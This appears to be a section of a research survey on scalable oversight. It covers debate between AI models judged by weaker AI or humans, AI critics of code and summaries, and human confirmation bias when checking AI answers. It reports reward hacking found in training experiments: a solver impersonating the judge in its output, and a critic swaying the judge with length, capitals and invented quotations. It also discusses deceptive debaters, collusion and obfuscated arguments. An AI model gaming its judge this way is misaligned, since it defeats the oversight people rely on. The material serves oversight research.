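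## Experiments with AI critics and weaker AI judges

Most experiments on debate use an AI model as the judge. Researchers usually pick one that is smaller or older than the debaters, to imitate the gap in ability between a person and a more capable AI system.

### Why AI models stand in for human judges

AI judges are fast and cheap. Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. Speed matters most to developers who want to train a model on the outcome of debates, because they need a verdict on every attempt the model makes. In a Google DeepMind blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for people to judge quickly. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training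 of the next, while people write the rules and audit the results. If so, experiments with AI judges also test an arrangement that developers will use.

Results obtained with AI judges may not hold for people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading a debate. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 per cent correct (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent (p = .068). The comparison is imperfect because people in the main debate group started at only 41 per cent, which left them more room to improve and less room to decline.

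An AI judge may also share the debaters' blind spots. In the paper that the blog post summarises, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. A person overseeing a far more capable system might make quite different mistakes.

### Assigned and chosen sides

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker language models judge stronger ones on several kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results of this comparison were mixed on tasks without such an information gap.

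A consultant assigned an answer at random argues for the wrong one half the time, which makes consultancy a weak comparison for debate. The 2024 experiments also included a version in which the consultant or one of the debaters chose which answer to defend. In debate, the other debater still had to oppose that choice. Judges in this version accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

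Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also dropped that requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version, a proposer writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic cannot help by revealing hidden text.

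Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give an updated account of the work in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. In a comment on it, Julian Michael, the first author of the New York experiment with human debaters, objected that their version was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and they agreed that it was not adversarial. Their experiment therefore shows how much a second opinion helps when the proposer makes an honest mistake, but not whether a judge can withstand a model that is trying to win with a false answer.

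### Results on code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The updated account adds three pairings on competition mathematics.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and faulty solutions. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

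and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge who accepted every solution when 60.8 per cent were correct would have an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it would never catch a faulty one. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. In the column for the critic's first message, the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening statement but no further speeches.

| Task | Debater / judge | Full debate | Critic's first message | Consultancy | Solution alone |
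|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 83.3 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 79.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 73.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 69.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
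| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 74.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made almost no difference in the other two. In plain accuracy, the three gains were 8 to 11 percentage points, largely because judges accepted fewer faulty solutions. With the Gemini models, for example, these mistakes fell from 18 to 8 per cent of all verdicts.

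Michael suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, since it penalises a judge for accepting nearly everything even if both judges are only guessing. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen models on code. The real judges differed by 14 points, while two judges who guessed at random but accepted solutions at the same rates would differ by about 1 point.

Elasky and colleagues count two of the three pairings in mathematics as successes because debate beat consultancy, in which the proposer defends its work without a critic. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. Hearing the proposer's defense made this judge worse, and adding a critic only brought it back to its earlier performance. For the larger Qwen models, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but beat the solution alone by only 5. A developer who had not planned to let the proposer defend its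 work would have gained little or nothing from debate in these tests. The three successes on code and logic are more convincing because debate beat both alternatives by at least 14 points.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues compared the three successful pairings on code and logic with the two others. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from faulty ones. Based on the published error counts, the critic led a judge that saw only the solution by about 18 points for the Gemini models, 12 for the Claude models and 19 for the larger Qwen models. In the two other pairings, the smaller Qwen critic led by only about 1 point, and the gpt-oss critic, though larger than its judge, did about 6 points worse.

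The debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in every pairing, but debate did not help in two of the pairings. This advantage in the critic was therefore not enough to make debate help.

Another test on the larger Qwen models supports this explanation. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters, consultancy's score rose from 69 to 81 while debate's stayed at about 84, so debate's lead fell from 14 points to 3. The better judge could already find most of the faults the critic would have pointed out.

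The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. The original instructions told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name an input that would make the program fail before rejecting it, and lean towards accepting a solution when in doubt. Removing these instructions raised the smaller judge's score for consultancy by 8 points and halved debate's lead to 7 points. They had apparently encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one case, both debaters correctly approved a program, but the judge rejected it for a supposed bug that the line above would have prevented. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it then produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

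### Checking an objection or taking it on trust

A better critic can help only if the judge makes good use of its objections. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that check an objection from judges that merely summarise it. They had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. In the three successful pairings, judges had done their own work in 78 to 100 per cent of the sampled verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82 per cent of the verdicts from consultancies but only 31 per cent of those from debates. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67 per cent for consultancies and 53 per cent for debates.

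One of the successes concerned a program for drawing a tree, a diagram in which every point except the first hangs from exactly one other. The user specifies the number of points, n, and a total, s. To check the total, one counts for each point how many points hang from it directly or indirectly, including itself, and adds up the counts. The smallest possible total comes from a star, in which every other point hangs directly from the first. The first point then counts n and each of the others counts 1, so the total is

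n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

The program rejected a request only if s was less than n, so with three points it would accept a total of 3 or 4, although the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one easy case, then wrongly approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the star. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, made up a new three-point case that neither debater had mentioned, found that the program's tree did not have the requested total, and correctly rejected the program.

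The gpt-oss judge failed on a problem about blocking points on a grid. The correct answer for n = 0 is 1, but the program printed 4. The critic identified this case, though it wrongly stated that the program would print 0. The judge wrote a table of checks, where it claimed that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge dismissed the critic and approved the program with 99 per cent confidence. Elasky and colleagues present this as a judge summarising testimony instead of checking it, but this judge also rejected the critic's claim. It produced what looked like a check without following the code, and an overseer who only looked for a completed table would have accepted it.

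The evidence that checking matters is weaker than the evidence for the critic's lead. In each of the five pairings, both conditions were present or both were absent, so the results cannot show whether checking has its own effect. The rates of checking also come from one AI reviewer's labels, and no person reviewed a sample of them.

The updated account gives a further reason for doubt. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell less, from 0.90 to 0.56, even though that judge supposedly did much less checking. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 and 0, so both judges reasoned independently to some extent. Cases that mislead a critic are also likely to be harder for any judge. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's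 benefit probably comes from judges accepting, without checking, the verdicts of a critic that is usually right. That raises accuracy as long as the critic is reliable, but it gives no protection against a critic that misleads deliberately.

### The value of the first objection

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings on code and logic, judges who saw only that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time, at between about a quarter and a half of the cost. On code, replacing the critic with a second consultant, so that two independent proposers each defended their own solution, did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smallest one worse.

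This result may not apply to every form of debate. The critic could think privately before its first message, and it had no reason to hold back its best argument. Rebuttals may matter more when a critic lies, because the proposer then needs a chance to expose the lie.

### Models that look for the disagreement together

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models try to resolve their disagreements instead of competing. The models first answered difficult multiple-choice questions independently, and the study used 620 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. In each round, each model read the other's argument and tried to identify the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depended. It then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when the models agreed or after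 five rounds, and a much weaker model gave the verdict. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

| Percentage correct | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Joint search for the crux | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
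| Better model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The joint search beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate did no better than the 50 per cent a judge would have scored by choosing at random between the two answers, one of which was always right. Compared with two separate advisers, the joint search did worse with one pair of models and much better with the other. On average, it scored slightly lower than always accepting the better model's first answer would have, though an overseer would need a record of past performance to know which model was better.

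The judge contributed very little. Jiang and colleagues show that its accuracy is approximately

P(both models settle on the truth) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the probability that the judge picks the right answer when they disagree. The models reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of the questions, so the judge's own skill could affect only the remaining few. When they agreed, one of the judges accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore mainly shows how well the models correct each other.

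Sometimes the models led each other to wrong answers, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64 per cent of the time before talking to GPT-4o. After the joint search, judges were right only about 38 per cent of the time. The method also lost its advantage over debate when the researchers used stronger judges.

The approach assumes that the models follow instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues argue that dishonest models would defeat debate as well. Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly agree, since two debaters who both want to fool the judge could collude. But when only one model is dishonest, a debate requires the honest one to keep objecting, whereas in a joint search the dishonest model can persuade it to agree. A judge who accepts nearly every answer the models agree on will then accept the false one.

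### Training models by debate

The 2018 proposal was to use debate to train models as well as to judge finished answers. If judges reward models for winning, and true answers are easier to defend, models should learn to give true answers. They might also learn to manipulate the judge. Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

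In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found an early sign that training models to win debates could do more good than harm. AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained this way. Judges' accuracy did not improve when consultants were trained to persuade them. The researchers assigned the debaters' sides, so they did not test whether training makes models choose true answers.

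Kenton and colleagues tested an AI critic with a weaker AI judge on competition mathematics. One Gemini model played both a solver, who wrote a solution, and a critic, who criticised it. A weaker Gemini model, which was not trained during the experiment, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

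Without a critic, the solver learned to hack the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate thus recovered

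(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of the shortfall. The difference of 2 points is small and comes from only seven training runs, four with a critic and three without. The lasting accuracy is more important. A developer who has no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on message length, it won on almost every problem by writing at length, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words, though the limit may also keep it from explaining a subtle error. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply made the weakened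 judge's verdicts more reliable but made no difference with the ordinary judge.

Wells and others ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found more serious hacking. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They note that the model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they believe Wells and others limited its reasoning for this reason, making the test less realistic. This may explain the difference, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own early runs suggest hacking by the critic is the normal outcome unless the rules prevent it.

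Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic as long as the solver learns to write correct solutions that survive its attacks. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts, and they discard it after training, keeping only the solver. This is a reasonable defence of debate as a training method, but it does not help a person who has to rely on the critic's objections when judging a finished answer.

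The experiment also casts doubt on how freely a critic can choose its side. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious faults, but training rewarded it more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Critics with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way. A developer who wants a critic that is free to agree must therefore reward it for agreeing when the solution is correct, which is hard to do without knowing the answer.

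In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues did train the critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely. A critic that can recognise a wrong answer may therefore still fail to convince a weaker judge.

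## Confirmation bias in people who check AI answers

In most experiments on debate, judges do not know which answer the AI system would give if asked directly, but people who check an AI system's work do. If these people also know that the system is usually right, they start out inclined to believe its answer and may read whatever they find as support. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two simple forms of help improve people's judgement in this situation. An extended version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail.

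### A second look at an earlier success

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others tested comprehension of long stories that participants had five minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

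Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that, on the factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong (p = .013). They did best when they sent none. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. This suggests that participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, rather than cross-examining the model.

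Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20 of them, including 8 that the model gets wrong. The simple strategy of using the person's answers to those 20 and the model's answers to the rest scores 83, without the person finding any fault in the model's reasoning. If a newer model gets 95 right and errs on only one of the 20 questions the person knows, the strategy adds one point and the person misses the other four errors.

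The transcripts are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. People probably talk longer about harder questions, so long conversations would tend to end in wrong answers even if cross-examination helped. The explanation also does not fit the story questions, where participants had no time to read the whole text and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

### Conversations with a model that was right three times in four

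For a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

Participants stated a probability for each answer, talked with the model for as long as they liked, and then stated them again. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question. Half of the participants first read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer, much like a one-round debate.

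| | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55 |
| People after talking to it | 69 |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73 |
| The model's own answers | 75 |

People who only talked to the model would have done significantly better by accepting its answer every time (p = .003). Those who also read both arguments scored 2 points lower than they would have by always accepting its answer, a difference that could easily be chance. The planned comparison between the two groups showed no significant benefit from the arguments.

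Participants correctly answered 72 (38 per cent) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their overall accuracy of 71 per cent implies that they correctly answered about 82 per cent of the questions the model had got right, so they rejected nearly a fifth of its correct answers.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20, the model had given the wrong answer when the researchers asked but gave the right one during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information. In the remaining 40, people either noticed that the model contradicted itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver.

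Showing arguments for both answers helped on the questions the model had got wrong (p < .001), with no matching loss on the others, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. If the whole 4-point difference between the groups came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions rose by about 16 points.

However, people who read the arguments stated less accurate probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for the others (lower is better, p = .006). They moved less towards the model's answers, and this caution was usually a mistake because three-quarters of those answers were correct. With a model that was wrong more often, the same caution might have improved their score.

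### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions on the same four subjects for $17.50 a question. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 wrongly.

For each question, participants gave an initial probability and then read GPT-4's answer and explanation. They knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then revised their probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

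If everyone used the full 20 minutes, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total. Their final answers were 73 per cent correct with the research questions and 74 per cent correct without them (p = .19). Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75 per cent, so participants must have rejected roughly one correct answer for every wrong one they corrected.

The research questions seemed to lower accuracy among the first 67 people (72 per cent against 74, p = .027) but not among the remaining 39, who could earn $15 extra for each correct answer. The payment may have made people more careful, but other instructions also changed, and the second group was small. The research questions made no significant difference to accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong.

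Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the questions written for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers would steer a non-expert towards the truth. Even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55 per cent would. The experiment therefore tested mediocre guidance, and better guidance might have helped.

Ten more people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50 and 58. Reading GPT-4's answer may have pulled both good and bad participants towards its score of 75. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the experimenters did not assign them at random.

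### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them on average, even when the answers were wrong, though confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones. One participant reported finding no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. ACH is meant to break the habit of checking only whether the evidence fits a favoured answer, but experiments have not shown that it does.

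In a single case, that participant's reasoning can be sound. Suppose that an AI answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and that a search turns up contrary evidence for 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. A person who finds none should raise the probability to

(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60) ≈ 0.83.

A person who finds contrary evidence should lower their confidence in the answer to about 27 per cent. Average confidence in the wrong answers should then fall from 75 to about 60 per cent. The size of the fall depends on the invented figures, but people who judge evidence correctly will not, on average, become more confident in false answers as they gather more evidence.

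The participants became more confident, so something went wrong in how they searched or how they weighed what they found. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but people without legal or medical training may also have misunderstood their sources, whatever they believed beforehand. The main experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone in it saw GPT-4's answer first. Researchers could separate them by showing half the participants a right answer and half a wrong answer to the same question, then comparing how the two groups read the same sources.

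Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which an oversight protocol with human judges beat a frontier model that advises the judge and chooses its own answer. In the debate experiments with human judges, by contrast, the advising model was wrong about half the time. Recchia and colleagues' own results cover two simple forms of help and do not show that longer debates would fail.

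### Critiques as help for human reviewers

A critique gives a reviewer a specific fault to check, which might counteract the tendency to trust the system. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to write such critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked people to find faults in summaries of stories and articles, with or without eight of these critiques. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more faults.

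But this increase could have come from people accepting bad critiques. To check, the researchers had writers produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The writers also judged the reviewers' other objections and found about the same share valid, 71 per cent with help and 73 per cent without.

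Reviewers made more mistakes with help because they raised more objections and the share that were invalid stayed steady. Their valid objections rose from 0.62 per summary without help to 0.96 with it. Given the shares above, their invalid objections rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one, then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

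CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know what balance would be best. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms, so their main contribution was to filter out mistakes.

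McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so for only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's effect, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false complaint, since nobody had planted an error in these answers.

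### How finding more errors can lower accuracy

Suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject 100 programs, 20 of which are faulty. A critic doubles the number of faulty programs the reviewer catches, but the reviewer also believes some of the critic's false alarms.

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Correct programs rejected (of 80) | 4 | 16 |
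| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 84 | 80 |

The critic leads to 8 more correct rejections and 12 more wrong ones, so accuracy falls by 4 points. In general, if a share f of the programs is faulty, accuracy falls whenever

(1 − f) × (rise in the false rejection rate) > f × (rise in the detection rate).

Here the left side is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If half the programs were faulty, the same critic would raise the same reviewer's accuracy from 67.5 to 80 per cent. An experiment that uses mostly faulty programs can therefore make a critic look useful even if the critic would reduce accuracy in ordinary work. Like a devil's advocate who corrects some papers and spoils others, the critic may still be worthwhile if a missed fault does far more harm than a needless rejection.

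Experiments should therefore count both needless rejections and missed errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested methods meant to make people think before accepting an AI draft. Each participant reviewed two sound drafts and three with errors, and the researchers scored the two kinds of mistake separately.

### What reviewers do with AI comments

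In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 professional developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Those who started from a review by GPT-4 kept 89 per cent of the issues it raised. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone but did not report a greater number of serious ones, and they concentrated on the lines mentioned in the AI review.

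Some developers instead received a review that correctly identified every planted fault, which the researchers presented as AI-generated. They still saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The tendency to check only the code the AI flags may be the greater danger, because reviewers can investigate a false alarm but nothing alerts them to a fault the AI missed.

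A company's own trial might miss such effects. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish firm WirelessCar. Although developers there worried about false alarms, they generally preferred to have the AI review first. Their preference does not show that they caught more faults that way.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving human raters AI critiques, but warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this risk in a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Raters recruited online judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for an AI fact-checker.

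On the 280 sentences where the AI reported the least confidence, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Leaving those sentences to the human raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Jain and colleagues then tried ten forms of AI help for the raters. Showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made raters rely on the AI too much. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This brought the combined system to 91.3 per cent. As raters gained practice, however, the search results and quotations stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate, a change that a one-session test would have missed.

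These experiments did not test critiques, but telling a reviewer that an answer contains an error resembles giving them an explanation with a verdict. It might therefore be safer for a critique to quote the suspect passage beside the relevant evidence and let the reviewer draw the conclusion.

A shared critique can also bring reviewers' ratings closer together without making them more accurate. In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference submission and rated the work 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range may reflect a fairer assessment or anchoring to the critique, and the trial had no correct rating to compare the ratings with.

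### Test sets with known errors

A person can reach the correct verdict without understanding the error. Suppose the payroll manager rejects the faulty program because the critic reported a leap-year problem that doesn't exist. The night-shift fault is still there, and the manager will be no better able to judge the next program. To detect such cases, researchers need to know exactly where each error is.

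*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. The flawed solutions mostly come with expert notes on what is wrong. The researchers used the datasets to test whether AI models could tell flawed solutions from correct ones and then name the error.

On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at spotting flawed solutions, but worse at identifying the flaw. On medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80 per cent of flawed solutions, while a single clinician did so in 34 per cent. A panel of clinicians might have done better, but the result still suggests that a human reviewer's agreement is weak evidence that a critique is right.

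The hardest cases were arguments that reached the correct verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model found the error in 40 per cent of them, and the human experts found it in 26 per cent. The experts often disagreed, so some of these arguments may have no single agreed error.

The datasets have limits as a test of oversight. People or models inserted many of the flaws on purpose, and these may differ from the errors of a model that is trying to deceive. An AI model decided whether each description of an error matched the expert's, which may have favoured some styles of explanation. On most of the datasets, the best models of 2025 already matched or beat the human experts used for comparison, so researchers will need harder problems to test how people oversee newer models.

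## Whether findings about analysts apply to people overseeing AI

People who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in them on average, even when the answers were wrong, much as an analyst might with a favourite hypothesis. This similarity suggests that methods that failed to help analysts will also fail to help overseers. But debate is supposed to work differently from an ACH matrix, and AI systems create some problems that intelligence agencies do not have.

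### The case for carrying the findings over

In both fields, the people who make the judgments have the same human weaknesses. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the ways human judges could introduce systematic error into the training of AI models. Carro and colleagues based their juries on psychological research into the wisdom of crowds. Neither group appears to have compared debate with ACH or with devil's advocacy in intelligence agencies, so the closer parallels are inferences from the experiments in each field.

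One such parallel is that judges follow procedures loosely. Only 5 of the 25 British analysts who used ACH applied its scoring rule as taught. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, an AI judge filled in a table of checks on a program without working through its code. So a protocol's written rules are a poor guide to what judges will do.

An orderly format can also hide a shared error. If two rows of an ACH matrix repeat one defector's story, or a jury of seven AI models consists of copies of the same model, the result appears to rest on more evidence than it does.

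A third possible parallel is weaker. Both fields adopted methods because they seemed sensible, but agencies taught ACH for years on very little evidence, while AI researchers published discouraging tests of debate within four years of proposing it.

### Why a lie should be easier to expose than to defend

The main argument against applying the findings to people overseeing AI is that debate has a theory of when it should work. ACH is based on an analogy with refutation in science, and its scoring rule can favour the less probable hypothesis. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, instead defined a game and asked which strategy would win it. Two models see a question and state their answers, then take turns making statements. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each model tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is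 harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The reasoning is that a false answer to a complicated question needs supporting claims, and at least one of them must be false or irrelevant. The opponent has to attack only one of the claims the liar must defend. If the liar supports that claim with further claims, at least one of those must also be faulty, and the opponent can attack it next. Each step narrows the dispute until it concerns something the judge can check.

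Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs.

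Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument has six levels below the main claim, there are a million claims at the bottom, and the judge rules on one. Marie Buhl, commenting online as marie db, expects people to judge one small claim more reliably than a whole answer. The judge does not have to understand the rest of the argument but must get this last claim right. The debaters must also be able to predict the ruling, because an honest debater chooses which claim to attack by anticipating how the dispute will end.

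Under the theory, debate also has a different purpose from an analytic technique. ACH has to help the analyst with each new problem, whereas Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. Once a model has learned that lying loses debates, it should answer honestly even when no debate is run. An experiment in which a person reads one debate and then answers a question tests whether people's verdicts are good enough to train on, but not whether training on them would produce an honest model.

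### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped this assumption. In its protocols, the honest debater can win with a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, even if the liar uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For the program above, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

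*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes early experiments with human debaters that had exposed another weakness in the original idea. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, so that both sides know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If a liar hides one error among 1,000 subclaims, an opponent who has to guess where it is will usually attack a true subclaim and lose.

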